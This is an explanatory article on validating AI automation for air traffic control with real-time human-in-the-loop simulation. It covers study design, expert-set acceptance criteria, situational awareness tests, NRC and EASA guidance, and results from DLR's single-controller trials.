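# Validating Human-AI Automation in Real-Time Simulation with Operational Experts

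## How a real-time simulation study works

Real-time simulation, also called human-in-the-loop simulation, lets researchers test a change to safety-critical work before it is introduced. Qualified people do their actual job in a simulator that runs at the speed of real operations, while researchers watch and record. Air traffic control has developed the method furthest, but other control rooms, including those of nuclear plants, also use it. When the change is new automation, researchers want to know whether traffic still moves safely, whether operators still grasp what is going on around them, and whether they understand what the automation is doing.

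### The controller's job

Away from airports, controllers divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. In Europe, a team of two usually works each sector. *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) describes how they split the job. The executive controller, also called the radar or tactical controller, talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. The planner controller agrees with neighbouring sectors how each aircraft will enter and leave. This agreement, called a coordination, sets the place and height at which an aircraft passes from one sector to the next. Sectors can merge when traffic is light. The London Area Control Centre has 32 basic sectors and typically runs them as 5 to 15 larger groups, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*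 (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026).

The executive controller directs aircraft by issuing clearances, which are instructions that pilots must follow. Pepper and colleagues list eleven types in common use in London, including flying a given heading, going straight to a waypoint, climbing or descending to a given level, changing speed and contacting the next sector. The controller uses them to preserve the separation minima, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A loss of separation occurs only when both distances are below the minimum, so two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart are still legally separated if one flies 1,000 feet above the other.

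Good controllers do more than keep aircraft the minimum distance apart. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that NATS, the British air traffic provider, teaches trainees to give clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. If one aircraft must climb across another's path, the trainee clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other and leaves the rest of the climb for later. If a trainee instead lets it climb straight through and the aircraft happen to stay separated, the record will also show no loss of separation, but an instructor will mark the run down.

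Computers already help with this work by predicting flight paths and flagging possible conflicts. But Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, after five decades of research, no system in operation automates the controller's decision-making.

### From briefing to debriefing

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran a typical study in Braunschweig in autumn 2023. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, wanted to know whether one controller with better tools could do the work of two, since nearly all European providers are short of staff. The six tools included one that highlighted conflicts due within five minutes, one that accepted requests from neighbouring sectors that created no conflict, and one that generated a new trajectory on request. The researchers saw this setup as a step towards a single controller working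 with an AI partner.

Seven controllers from Germany and Austria took part. Their screens resembled the system that Germany uses for its upper airspace, and the simulated traffic flew through a real sector over the north-west of the country. People known as simulated pilots played the crews of all the aircraft, answering the controller and carrying out the instructions. Other people played the controllers of neighbouring sectors.

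These role-players also introduced scripted problems: a radio failure, an incorrect readback from a pilot, a sick passenger, and an aircraft climbing at a different rate from the one its pilot had just acknowledged. The researchers gave most of these events a time window and several options, and avoided tying them to a particular aircraft. This made controllers less likely to recognise an event from an earlier run, and let the role-players adapt to what the controller had done. Even so, Hunger and colleagues describe their results as holding for nominal conditions. They recommended further study of non-nominal scenarios, meaning those with a failure, an emergency or wrong advice from the automation.

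Each pair of controllers stayed for three days. They spent the first day on briefings about the project and the unfamiliar sector, followed by training with both the ordinary system and the new one. Over the next two days, they completed seven one-hour runs. In the baseline runs, two controllers worked the sector as they would today. In the solution runs, one controller worked it alone with the tools, and the researchers kept the other away so that he would not learn anything by watching. The researchers tested both set-ups with light traffic, at 40% of the sector's declared capacity (the most aircraft it may accept in a given period), and with heavier traffic, at 80%. They stopped at 80% because they assumed that in an unfamiliar sector it would feel like 100% in a familiar one.

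The simulator logged the position, speed and level of every aircraft, every coordination, and the number and length of radio calls. Every three minutes a prompt asked the controller to rate his workload from 1 to 5, and the computer timed his answer. The analysis covered 47 minutes of each hour, leaving out the periods when traffic built up and the run wound down. Afterwards the researchers ran both traffic samples once more with nobody controlling, which showed what the same aircraft would do if they just followed their flight plans.

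In the debriefing, participants can explain the recorded performance. Kling, Papp and Rohács, in *Integrating Human Factors in Real-Time Simulations*, describe the practice at the Hungarian provider HungaroControl, where a specialist in human factors (the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work) observes the runs and can use the logged performance to start the discussion. In their view, controllers are experts whose opinion counts, not just experimental subjects, and the team may have to give up its planned experimental design if a concept plainly fails on the first morning.

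### Comparing controllers with themselves

The DLR study used a within-subjects design, in which every participant works under every condition. Researchers prefer this design because it separates a tool's effect from differences between people. Suppose Anna normally needs 20 seconds to spot a conflict, Ben needs 30, and a new tool saves each of them 4 seconds. If Anna works without the tool and Ben works with it, their times are 20 and 26 seconds, and the tool seems to slow detection. If each of them works both ways, Anna's time falls from 20 to 16 seconds and Ben's from 30 to 26, so the 4-second saving is clear despite the difference between them.

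Practice can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose that anyone's second run is 3 seconds faster simply because it is the second. If Anna and Ben both start without the tool, it appears to save an average of 7 seconds instead of 4. Counterbalancing, or varying the order between participants, can cancel out this effect. Anna starts without the tool and appears to gain 7 seconds (20 without the tool, then 13 with it). Ben starts with it and appears to gain only 1 (26 with the tool, then 27 without). The average is 4 again, provided that practice helps equally in either order, which is not certain when a tool changes how people work.

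Full counterbalancing is often impractical because everyone in a large exercise works under the same condition at the same time. HungaroControl's simulator, for example, has 34 controller positions. Kling and colleagues therefore recommend using few variables with two settings each, using at least two traffic samples, and rotating people between positions. DLR changed the order of the set-ups from pair to pair and gave the same flights new callsigns in each set-up. With seven participants, chance could still have a large effect on the results.

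### Awareness of the traffic, understanding of the automation

Controllers call situational awareness "having the picture". The standard definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a controller sees one aircraft heading east and another heading north (perception), realises that they are at the same altitude on crossing routes (comprehension), and works out that in six minutes they will pass 3 miles apart unless she acts (projection). Researchers can test each level with questions put to the operator during a run (called probes) or with questionnaires afterwards.

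Understanding the automation is different. It means knowing what the automation is doing and why, what it will do next, and when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a tool advises the same controller to send the northbound aircraft down 1,000 feet, and predicts that it will be clear in time. She could answer any question about the traffic, but she does not know that the tool assumes a standard rate of descent for that type of aircraft. She thinks it has allowed for a slow one. The assumption can matter a good deal. When Pepper and colleagues checked an industry-standard performance model against a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, its predicted rate of descent was wrong by about 1,000 feet per minute on average. A model fitted to local flights reduced the error to 566 feet per minute.

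Understanding of the automation and awareness of the situation are easiest to separate when the automation only gives advice. Once it steers aircraft itself, nobody can project where an aircraft will be in five minutes without some idea of what the automation will do with it, so poor understanding of the automation also reduces awareness.

### What counts as evidence

The purpose of a real-time simulation study is validation, which the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) defines as determining that a design is appropriate for its intended purpose. Verification is the narrower check that engineers built the system to specification. An alarm that sounds exactly five minutes before every predicted conflict, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if controllers need eight minutes to solve such conflicts calmly.

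Experts contribute before and after the simulation runs. In a-priori expert judgement, they settle the scenarios, the hazards to look for, the actions they would expect of a competent operator, and the acceptance criteria, which are the values a measure must reach for the system to pass. They do this before any data exist. A-posteriori expert judgement is what experts conclude after seeing or taking part in the runs, through ratings, reports and debriefings. Objective measures come between the two and are quantities that a fixed rule computes from the simulator's record, such as the number of losses of separation.

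Experts who judge a system beforehand can plan only for the hazards they think of, often in a system that nobody has yet worked with. Objective measures can be accurate and still be hard to interpret. In the DLR study, controllers took 8.3 seconds on average to answer the workload prompt in the two-person baseline and 6.6 seconds when working alone with the tools. Slow answers usually indicate that a person is busy, so the tools seem to have reduced workload. But Hunger and colleagues also point out that a controller in a pair may have been talking to his colleague and looking away from the screen. In DLR's later study of twelve controllers with heavier traffic, Hunger and Materne found instead that single controllers answered more slowly than teams, while the workload that people reported did not differ significantly.

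Asking the experts afterwards is not enough either. The National Research Council reviewed evidence that people do not always perform best with the designs they prefer, and concluded that verbal reports can explain other measures but cannot replace them. Observers can see what a controller does but must guess what the controller knows. They may also disagree with one another, so researchers check inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent experts agree when they rate the same performance.

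### Between computer models and live traffic

Real-time simulation is slow and expensive, so developers normally run cheaper tests first. In fast-time simulation, the computer simulates everyone, including the controller, and runs faster than real time. The London simulator that Pepper and colleagues built runs at about 10 times real speed for the whole centre, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. These speeds allow thousands of trials of a new route or algorithm. But fast-time simulation cannot show how a tired or distracted person would cope because, as the National Research Council noted, it leaves out the human variability that real-time simulation includes.

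Live trials, at the other end, capture habits and workarounds that people may not bring into a simulator. But researchers have much less control over events in a live trial, and they cannot arrange an emergency with passengers on board.

European air traffic research organises these methods using the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). According to an article on validation in ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022), by a firm that helped write the method, its developers produced the first version in 2005 because too few research ideas were reaching operations. E-OCVM's main idea is that the evidence should match the maturity of the concept. SESAR JU's *Introduction to the SESAR 2020 Programme Execution* (2015), a guide to the EU's air traffic research programme, pairs E-OCVM's maturity levels with technology readiness levels, a general scale from 1 (a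 bare principle) to 9 (a proven system).

| Stage | Readiness level | Purpose | Evidence on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2 | Set the scope of the concept | Expected benefits and a first assessment |
| V2 | 4 | Show that it is feasible | Interim figures, including safety, human performance and cost |
| V3 | 6 | Develop and integrate it before industrial production | Complete, final figures |
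| Demonstration (where needed) | 7 | Confirm readiness at larger scale | Results from early versions of the real system in an operational setting |

The programme decides at a gate after each level whether the concept may proceed. Kling and colleagues place both fast-time and real-time simulation at V2, where a small exercise is often enough, and reserve large exercises for mature concepts close to implementation. The significance of a good result therefore depends on the level. Seven controllers may be adequate for the DLR study, which was a proof of concept, but they would provide weak evidence for putting the system into service.

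### What AI changes

E-OCVM was developed when new tools mostly helped people do their existing jobs, and it was last updated in 2010. The firm writing for ATC Network thinks its fundamentals are sound but expects the current method to miss problems in systems that use AI.

One reason is that developers no longer write down all of the behaviour. Hawk, one of the experimental agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, so an engineer who dislikes one of its decisions can look for the rule behind it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error over many thousands of simulated hours, has no such rules to check, and it may have learned something its makers never intended. Pepper and colleagues warn that if aircraft in the training simulator always fly the same perfect paths, many learning methods will in effect memorise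 those paths and then do badly with real traffic. Smooth runs in a handful of scenarios are weaker evidence for a trained agent than for one whose rules an expert can read. The trained agent's performance may also change in service with the quality of the data it receives, so the article in ATC Network calls for validation to continue through deployment and into daily operation. The same article says that a single real-time exercise can take months to plan, run and report, which is awkward because developers may retrain the software in that time.

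The other reason is that the human's job changes from doing the work to supervising it. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents a "digital controller" that acts as a partner to a single human controller. To issue a clearance, controllers have to look at the aircraft, check its neighbours and think ahead, which keeps them aware of the traffic. Someone who watches a machine issue clearances can skip these steps. People are also poor at watching for rare events. The result is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the supervisor's awareness fades while the automation works well and has to be rebuilt in very little time when the automation fails. Operators who trust the system too much make the problem worse because they stop checking it. Hunger and colleagues add that with only one person at the desk, there is no second controller to notice these lapses.

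The National Research Council cites a study of 301 Canadian incident reports in which errors were associated with moderate or low workload, not with the busiest periods. Controllers probably spend most of their time at those levels, so the count does not prove that quiet periods are riskier, but it does show that mistakes also happen when workload is comfortable. A study in which the automation never fails would not reveal whether supervisors had lost track of the traffic. Researchers therefore have to let the automation work well for long enough that attention can drift, and then make it fail.

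## What experts decide before the simulation

Before the first run, researchers and operational experts decide which failure to stage, when to stage it, what a competent controller would do about it, and what the acceptance criteria are. Researchers need the first three to learn anything from the staged failure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out this work in detail in NUREG-0711, the guide it uses to review new control rooms and changes to old ones. The guide includes integrated system validation, in which crews run the plant in a simulator to show that equipment, software, procedures and people work safely together. In *Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 report for the NRC, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues argue that testing the components one by one is not enough, because a complex system's performance depends on how its parts interact.

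### Choosing what can go wrong

Experts first identify hazards. Air traffic controllers, for example, can go through an ordinary hour at their sector and ask what the automation might do wrong at each point, who would notice, and what would happen if nobody did. Experts can also draw on risk analyses and operating experience. In nuclear power, the NRC tells companies seeking design approval to use the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates which chains of failures contribute most to accident risk. The companies should also include tasks that have caused trouble in past operation.

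Experts can start validating a system long before there is anything to simulate. In ASTAIR, a European research project on using AI to manage taxiing aircraft, researchers held workshops with operational staff before the design was settled. Such workshops can reveal hazards and working habits that manuals don't record. But people who have only heard a system described can't say how quickly they would notice its mistakes.

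Experts next choose the scenarios. The NRC wants these to vary in the state of the plant, the tasks people perform and the circumstances that make errors likely. They should include startup, shutdown, the loss of displays and automatic controls, and accidents. Operators should have to monitor an automatic system that matters for safety and face problems that their procedures do not fully cover.

The guide's example of such a problem is a broken steam generator tube, which in one common type of reactor lets radioactive water leak into the steam side of the plant. Radiation monitors normally detect the leak, but if they have failed too, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Procedures may help the crew treat the symptoms, but to find the cause they have to reason from what they know of the plant's design.

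The circumstances the NRC lists include fatigue, poor lighting, heavy workload and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. The sudden rush matters most for supervisors of AI because it resembles the moment when automation fails after working well all morning.

The experts then write out each scenario, specifying the starting conditions, the time or reading that triggers each failure, the role-players' answers, the data to collect and the event that ends the run. The NRC wants enough detail that every crew faces the same problem. DLR used a looser script in Braunschweig, which keeps events unexpected but makes times harder to compare, because one controller may get an easier version of the problem than another.

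### Writing down the right response

For each scenario, the NRC asks applicants to identify the primary tasks, which are the operator's actual work of monitoring, detecting a problem, assessing it, planning a response and carrying it out. If the crew skips one, the researchers record an error of omission. Any action that departs from the list may be an error of commission. Applicants separately list secondary tasks, which are those the interface creates, such as searching through screens for the right display.

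The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme with a simulated nuclear control room in Norway, developed a way to score a crew against such a list. In its Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS), experts work through the scenario beforehand, list the activities that would solve it well and weight them by importance. During the run, an observer marks which activities the crew completes.

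In an air traffic simulation where an aircraft's radio fails, for example, the experts might list four activities: noticing that the pilot has not answered (3 points), moving other traffic out of the way (3), trying another frequency (2) and warning the next sector (2). A controller who does everything except warn the next sector scores 8 out of 10. The observer mostly records whether each activity happened, which leaves less room for personal taste than giving an overall mark. But a controller who asks another pilot to relay a message to the silent aircraft may have found a good solution and still gets no points for it unless the experts thought of it in advance.

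IFE, Halden's host institute, also offers a related method called SCORE (IFE, 2022). It has developed SCORE since 2010 in its own research and in control-room validation projects for the nuclear industry. Experts using SCORE also prepare the evaluation scheme before the scenario. Instructors and observers then use the scheme during and after the run, and operators can use it to assess themselves.

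### Turning "adequate awareness" into a test

Suppose an AI issues the routine clearances in a sector while a controller supervises, and the project's stated aim is that "the controller's awareness is adequate". That aim is too vague for any result to contradict. The experts make it testable by asking what the controller needs the awareness for. One answer is to catch the AI's mistakes in time to correct them.

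The experts pick an outdated wind forecast from their list of hazards. The AI predicts that two aircraft at the same level will pass 8 nautical miles apart, but in the actual wind they will pass 3 miles apart. The experts expect the controller in the simulation to turn one of the aircraft. They measure the time from when an attentive controller could first see the problem on the screen to when the controller in the simulation starts to give a correcting instruction.

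To find the threshold, the experts work backwards from the loss of separation:

- The problem becomes visible 300 seconds before separation is lost.
- A gentle turn needs 120 seconds to open up enough distance.
- The instruction, the pilot's readback and the pilot's reaction take 30 seconds.
- The controller must therefore start speaking within 300 − 120 − 30 = 150 seconds.

The experts keep another 30 seconds in reserve, so the acceptance criterion is a correcting instruction within 120 seconds.

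They also need a scenario in which a controller could fail. If a conflict alert flashes as soon as the problem appears, a controller who has been daydreaming will pass as easily as one who has followed the traffic. The experts give the alert the same outdated wind forecast as the AI, so the alert stays silent. This is realistic if both tools take their weather from one source. They let the AI work faultlessly for 40 minutes before the error, and they put enough other traffic on the screen that the two aircraft do not stand out.

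The criterion must also cover the number of runs. Suppose twelve controllers each face the scenario once and all twelve must meet the deadline. If one controller in ten would miss it in real service, there is still about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that all twelve will pass. The team would need 29 controllers to bring that chance below 5%. Few studies can recruit so many, so the experts should know beforehand that twelve passes would be weak evidence of a low failure rate. The NRC asks applicants to allow a margin of error when they interpret results, since performance may vary more in the real plant than in the test.

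Even a good threshold of this kind covers only part of awareness. A controller might correct the conflict in time because she happened to look at the right corner of the screen, while another might see it at once but take a minute to decide what to do. The experts could add a probe question, timed shortly before the problem becomes urgent, about which aircraft will need action in the next five minutes, and set a separate threshold for the answers.

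### Measures that decide and measures that explain

The NRC separates pass/fail measures, which determine whether the design is validated, from diagnostic measures, which help explain how people performed and why they made errors. The applicant must resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design can be accepted.

In the wind example, the 120-second limit is a pass/fail measure. If a controller takes 170 seconds, the diagnostic measures may show why. These are the simulator's record of which aircraft she selected, her workload ratings and her answer to the probe. She may never have noticed the pair, which might call for a better display, or she may have noticed it and believed the AI's prediction, in which case the AI might need to show the age of its wind data.

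Applicants should label every measure as pass/fail or diagnostic in advance. Otherwise, a team whose controllers did badly on the probes could decide afterwards that the probes were only diagnostic. The NRC asks for measures of situational awareness in each scenario but lets applicants choose the labels. An applicant can therefore measure awareness carefully and still propose to judge the result only by whether the plant stayed within its limits, so reviewers have to check the labels as well as the list of measures.

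### Where a threshold comes from

Measuring performance does not establish whether it is good enough. O'Hara and colleagues distinguish four bases for deciding that: a requirement, a benchmark system, a norm and expert judgement.

A requirement, such as the 120-second limit or the time allowed for a critical operator action in a nuclear plant, comes from engineering analysis. It is usually the easiest basis to defend because anyone can follow the reasoning from the number to the accident it should prevent. But the number depends on assumptions that may be wrong. If pilots take 50 seconds to respond instead of 30, most of the reserve is gone. Engineers also cannot calculate from the flight paths how tired or busy a controller may acceptably be.

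For questions like that, researchers can compare the new system with a benchmark, an existing system that people accept. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of requiring that workload not exceed the level at "Plant X", which has a good operating history and whose operators find their workload acceptable. Researchers have to measure both systems under similar conditions. DLR's comparison of a single controller with today's two-person team uses the same approach. The drawback is that the old system's weaknesses become part of the standard for the new one. Some measures also have no benchmark. For example, today's controllers cannot show how quickly a supervisor should catch an AI's mistake, because no AI issues clearances in their sectors.

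A norm is based on results from many earlier systems. O'Hara and colleagues cite the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate their workload on six scales. The aerospace industry has used it to evaluate so many designs that a new score can be compared with past ones. O'Hara and colleagues suggest that developing norms may be a job for a whole industry, because it is a heavy burden for one designer. Norms for supervising an AI controller will take time to develop, since there are hardly any earlier systems to measure.

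That leaves experts to set many of the numbers themselves. Suppose five instructors each say what share of probes about coming conflicts a controller should answer correctly before they would trust her to supervise the AI alone. They answer 70%, 80%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The average, 83%, hides their disagreement. The instructor who said 70% may think a controller can safely forget aircraft that need no attention, while the one who said 95% may have imagined questions only about urgent conflicts. If they discuss their reasons, they may find they need two thresholds or better questions.

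O'Hara and colleagues expect any full validation to combine several bases. Expert judgement also has other uses. NATS ran workshops to build its scheme for assessing AI agents, and statisticians can treat experts' expectations as a prior, a starting estimate that they then revise using results from the runs.

### What European aviation regulation asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper on machine learning and published Issue 2 in March 2024. It covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. Its objectives describe what an applicant's system should be able to do. Several concern human factors (HF) or explainability (EXP), and a real-time simulation could test at least part of them.

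| Objective | What EASA asks of the design | What a simulation could test |
|---|---|---|
| HF-02 | Reinforce the user's situational awareness | Whether controllers answer more probes correctly with the AI than without it |
| HF-03 | Support shared situational awareness | Whether controllers find and correct a wrong assumption in the AI's picture of the traffic |
| HF-04 | Ask the user to cross-check decisions where procedures require it | Whether controllers catch planted errors in the time available |
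| HF-05 | Propose a better solution, with reasons, when a strategy is poor, and accept rejection | Whether controllers take good proposals and turn down bad ones |
| HF-06 | In complex abnormal situations, share a diagnosis and a plan | Whether controllers recover sooner and choose the right response |
| EXP-15 | Time explanations to suit the situation and the user's needs | Whether controllers can use an explanation before they have to act |
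| EXP-19 | Inform the user of unsafe operating conditions | Whether the right action follows soon enough |

Other objectives depend less on the simulator. Under HF-01, for example, the AI should build its own representation of the situation, and engineers can check much of this representation by comparing the software's data with the simulated traffic.

None of these objectives sets a numerical threshold. EXP-19 calls for information that lets the user act "in a timely manner", and HF-04 calls for enough time to intervene. An applicant and its experts still have to turn such phrases into seconds, as in the wind example, and justify the result.

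EASA's discussion of explanations helps in choosing scenarios. A detailed explanation may improve understanding, but it takes effort to absorb and can slow a user down in a critical situation. A system whose explanations work well in quiet periods might therefore fail in a busy emergency, so a test should include both. EASA also notes that people who trust a system may accept less detail. Controllers who say that a short explanation was enough may therefore have trusted the AI without understanding it.

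EASA moved from guidance towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on human factors, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

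In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. That September, EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities and listed NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal.

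The September paper suggests that an authority could ask an applicant whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

The question about the safety assessment is hard to answer for many research studies. Researchers want to know whether a concept is promising enough to develop further, and showing that workload was no higher than today may be enough for that. An authority has to decide whether a particular product is safe to use, so it needs to know which hazard each result bears on and whether the product is still the same as the prototype the controllers tested. HUCAN, another European research project, set out to develop an approach to certifying highly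 automated air traffic systems. In the wind example, the threshold is connected to the safety assessment from the start because the experts derived it from a hazard. A general finding that controllers felt aware of the traffic would be much harder to connect to the assessment.

### How prior judgement goes wrong

Experts tend to picture the present job because it is the one they know. O'Hara and colleagues discuss this problem for workload predictions, which designers sometimes ask experts to make from a description of a new system. These predictions are very subjective, and experts may differ widely. Experts predict better when they can reason from existing systems, and the method becomes less applicable the further a design departs from what operators know.

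An AI that issues clearances is very different from what controllers know. When asked how it might fail, they may think of what goes wrong between human colleagues, such as a misheard level or a forgotten coordination. They are less likely to think of an AI that handles two nearly identical situations differently, or one that revises ten clearances at once. A detailed analysis of the new tasks or an hour with a prototype can help them predict such failures. Developers can also use fast-time simulation to run the AI through thousands of traffic samples and collect the cases in which it behaved badly. The experts then choose among these failures. This method finds only mistakes that the computer model can reproduce, so it adds to the experts' own list rather than replacing it.

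Familiar failures are also attractive because they are convenient. The NRC warns applicants against using too many scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to run, or that resemble textbook accidents that fit the procedures neatly. A radio failure, for instance, is easy to stage, and controllers train for it. Testing it shows that they can handle a radio failure but may reveal little about whether they understand the AI.

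Independence is part of the remedy. The NRC wants a validation team whose members have never belonged to the design team, though they may work for the same organisation. Such a team has less reason to protect particular design choices, but it may still be under pressure from its employer's deadlines. An outside scenario writer would be more independent, but would need time to learn the system well enough to find its weak points. The NRC also excludes test participants who belong to the design organisation, took part in earlier evaluations, or were chosen because they perform well. A project that can recruit only seven controllers, the number DLR recruited, will find these conditions hard to meet.

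A subtler fault is setting a criterion that the design was always going to meet. Suppose the developers in the wind example have already seen controllers correct the AI's mistakes in 60 to 90 seconds. A limit of 120 seconds may still be right, since it follows from the flight paths. But if the experts had picked that limit without deriving it, nobody could tell whether they based it on safety or on the earlier results.

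Before the experts commit to their criterion, they can check whether it distinguishes a controller who has been following the traffic from one who has just arrived. They might run the same scenario with a controller who has spent the past 40 minutes in another room and sits down just as the problem becomes visible. If she also gives the correction within 120 seconds, the criterion does not make that distinction, and the experts need a harder scenario or another measure.

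The way a team assigns scenarios to crews can also let a flawed design pass. O'Hara and colleagues imagine a weak crew that gets all the easy scenarios and a strong crew that gets all the hard ones. Both succeed and the design looks sound, but the weak crew might have failed the hard scenarios. With so few crews, random assignment would not reliably prevent this. O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend giving each crew a similar range of difficulty and varying the order of the scenarios.

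Registering the criteria, the scenarios and the labels on the measures before the runs begin is the most direct protection against choosing criteria to suit the results. An applicant that wants the NRC to review its method in advance must submit the actual scenarios, measures and criteria, not a promise to work them out later. But NUREG-0711 also allows an applicant to skip this step and submit the finished results with a description of the method, so the NRC may not see the criteria until after the applicant knows the results.

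Registration makes exploratory work less flexible. If a concept plainly fails on the first morning, as can happen at HungaroControl, following a rigid protocol would waste the remaining days. The team can still change the protocol if it records what it changed and why, as the NRC requires for any departure from test procedures. The runs before the change then become a pilot study, and under the NRC's guidance, the controllers who took part in them should not return for the validation itself.

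## Logged performance compared with current practice

Researchers can use the simulator's log to calculate how often aircraft came too close to each other, how often they left the sector at the wrong level, how far they flew, how much fuel they burned and how long the controller spent talking. These calculations don't rely on anyone's opinion, but researchers still have to choose which events to count and what to compare the counts with. These choices mattered a great deal in DLR's 2023 study of single-controller operation.

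### Counting what comes before an accident

Air traffic control exists to prevent collisions, but collisions are far too rare to count in a simulation. Researchers therefore count precursors, which are much more frequent events that can lead to an accident. Hunger and colleagues describe a model from the EU's air traffic research programme that orders the precursors of a mid-air collision. The sequence starts with a planned conflict, in which two aircraft will come too close unless somebody intervenes, and ends with a near collision and then a collision.

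Events early in the sequence are plentiful but only loosely related to safety. The number of predicted conflicts, for example, depends mostly on the traffic researchers choose to simulate. Losses of separation are more serious, and a few hours of simulation can still produce some, but they vary a lot in severity. FOCA, the Swiss civil aviation authority, gives the example of a private jet that takes off behind a slower airliner on the same route and briefly gets too close before the controller corrects its path. That counts as one loss of separation, as does a near miss in which only luck kept the aircraft apart. Researchers therefore also record how long each loss lasted and how close the aircraft came.

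Fewer precursors mean fewer accidents only if each precursor is still as likely to lead to an accident. Suppose one in 1,000 losses of separation becomes a near collision when two controllers work a sector, because the second often notices what the first has missed. With one controller, the figure might be one in 400. Even if that controller had half as many losses, there would be 25% more near collisions.

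### A fixed threshold or a reference system

Researchers can judge a count in two ways. In the absolute method, they compare it with a fixed threshold, such as a tolerable number of accidents per flight hour. A few hours of simulation are too short to measure a rate that low, so they need a mathematical model, which is highly uncertain, to estimate accident risk from what they observed. In the relative method, they compare the count with that of a benchmark system. This shows whether the new system did better or worse, but not how safe it is.

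DLR used the relative method, with today's two-person team as the reference. With this method, an unrealistic simulator does little harm if it distorts both set-ups equally. The role-players in Braunschweig deliberately left controllers' mistakes uncorrected, whereas a real pilot would ask for a lower level and a real neighbouring controller would ring up to complain. Error counts were therefore higher than in real operations for both teams and single controllers.

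But the reference also has to resemble the practice that people consider safe. In heavy traffic, the two-person teams lost separation six times in seven runs, or about once per hour of analysed time. No provider would tolerate that rate in service. The teams were working in an unfamiliar sector, on a system they had learned the day before, with nobody to catch their mistakes. A single controller who does better than these teams may still do worse than an experienced team in its own sector.

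### What changed between the two set-ups

The seven controllers were all men, with an average age of 31 and between eight and nine years of experience. Six worked in pairs, and the seventh worked with an air traffic expert. Each controller also worked alone, once in light traffic (40% of declared capacity) and once in heavy traffic (80%). The teams completed four light runs and seven heavy ones, because the partners swapped roles and repeated the heavy scenario.

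Single controllers had the tools described earlier for accepting neighbouring sectors' requests and generating new paths. The one that highlighted conflicts, called Attention Guidance, also drew attention to sick passengers, failed messages and aircraft entering the sector. The other three tools gave controllers further information:

- The Boundary Arrival Task Manager listed aircraft by the time they would leave the sector, with their exit levels and any traffic in the way.
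- The Dynamic Heatmap shaded the areas where traffic would become dense.
- Sonification used sounds to announce events such as a new arrival or an aircraft climbing at the wrong rate.

The researchers assumed that every aircraft could receive routine instructions as text over a data link, and the simulated pilots answered about as quickly as they would have by voice. Hunger and colleagues say pilots today usually take two minutes to respond to such messages.

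Three things therefore changed at once: one controller worked instead of two, the tools were added, and most instructions moved from the radio to the data link. No run had two controllers with the tools and data link, or one controller without them, so the results apply to the three changes together and it is hard to say which one produced them. Hunger and colleagues think the data link was the main cause and would also help two-person teams, so a team that had it might have been much harder to outperform.

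The light-traffic runs are also less informative than they look. Hunger and colleagues cite earlier work which assumed that a second controller adds 60% to a sector's capacity. On that assumption, one controller without any help could handle 62.5% (100/160) of what a team can. If that is roughly right, a single controller could have coped with the light traffic without the tools.

### Losses of separation and wrong exit levels

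| Average per run | Team, light traffic | Single, light traffic | Team, heavy traffic | Single, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Deviations from the agreed exit level | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Deviations of more than 1,000 feet | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Controller's time on the radio | 395 s (14%) | 48 s (2%) | 608 s (22%) | 55 s (2%) |

Single controllers had no losses of separation in 14 runs. Teams had seven in 11 runs, all but one in heavy traffic. The six heavy-traffic losses lasted 29 seconds on average. The aircraft came within an average of 3 nautical miles horizontally and 448 feet vertically, though not necessarily at the same moment.

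The researchers counted only cases with less than 800 feet of vertical separation, although the minimum is 1,000, because an aircraft may legally show up to 200 feet off its level on radar. This rule removed seven cases, five of them from the single-controller runs, but none was a close call, since each had at least 988 feet of separation. Every case they counted had 733 feet or less, so any limit between those two figures would have given the same result. Hunger and colleagues published the figures for the removed cases, so readers can check this.

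Hunger and colleagues call the zero "not significant but remarkable". If both set-ups were equally safe and the six heavy-traffic losses were independent, the chance of all six landing on the teams would be 1 in 64. But losses in a simulator are not independent, because one weak pair or one awkward conflict in the traffic sample can cause several. The published averages do not show whether the six came from six runs or from two.

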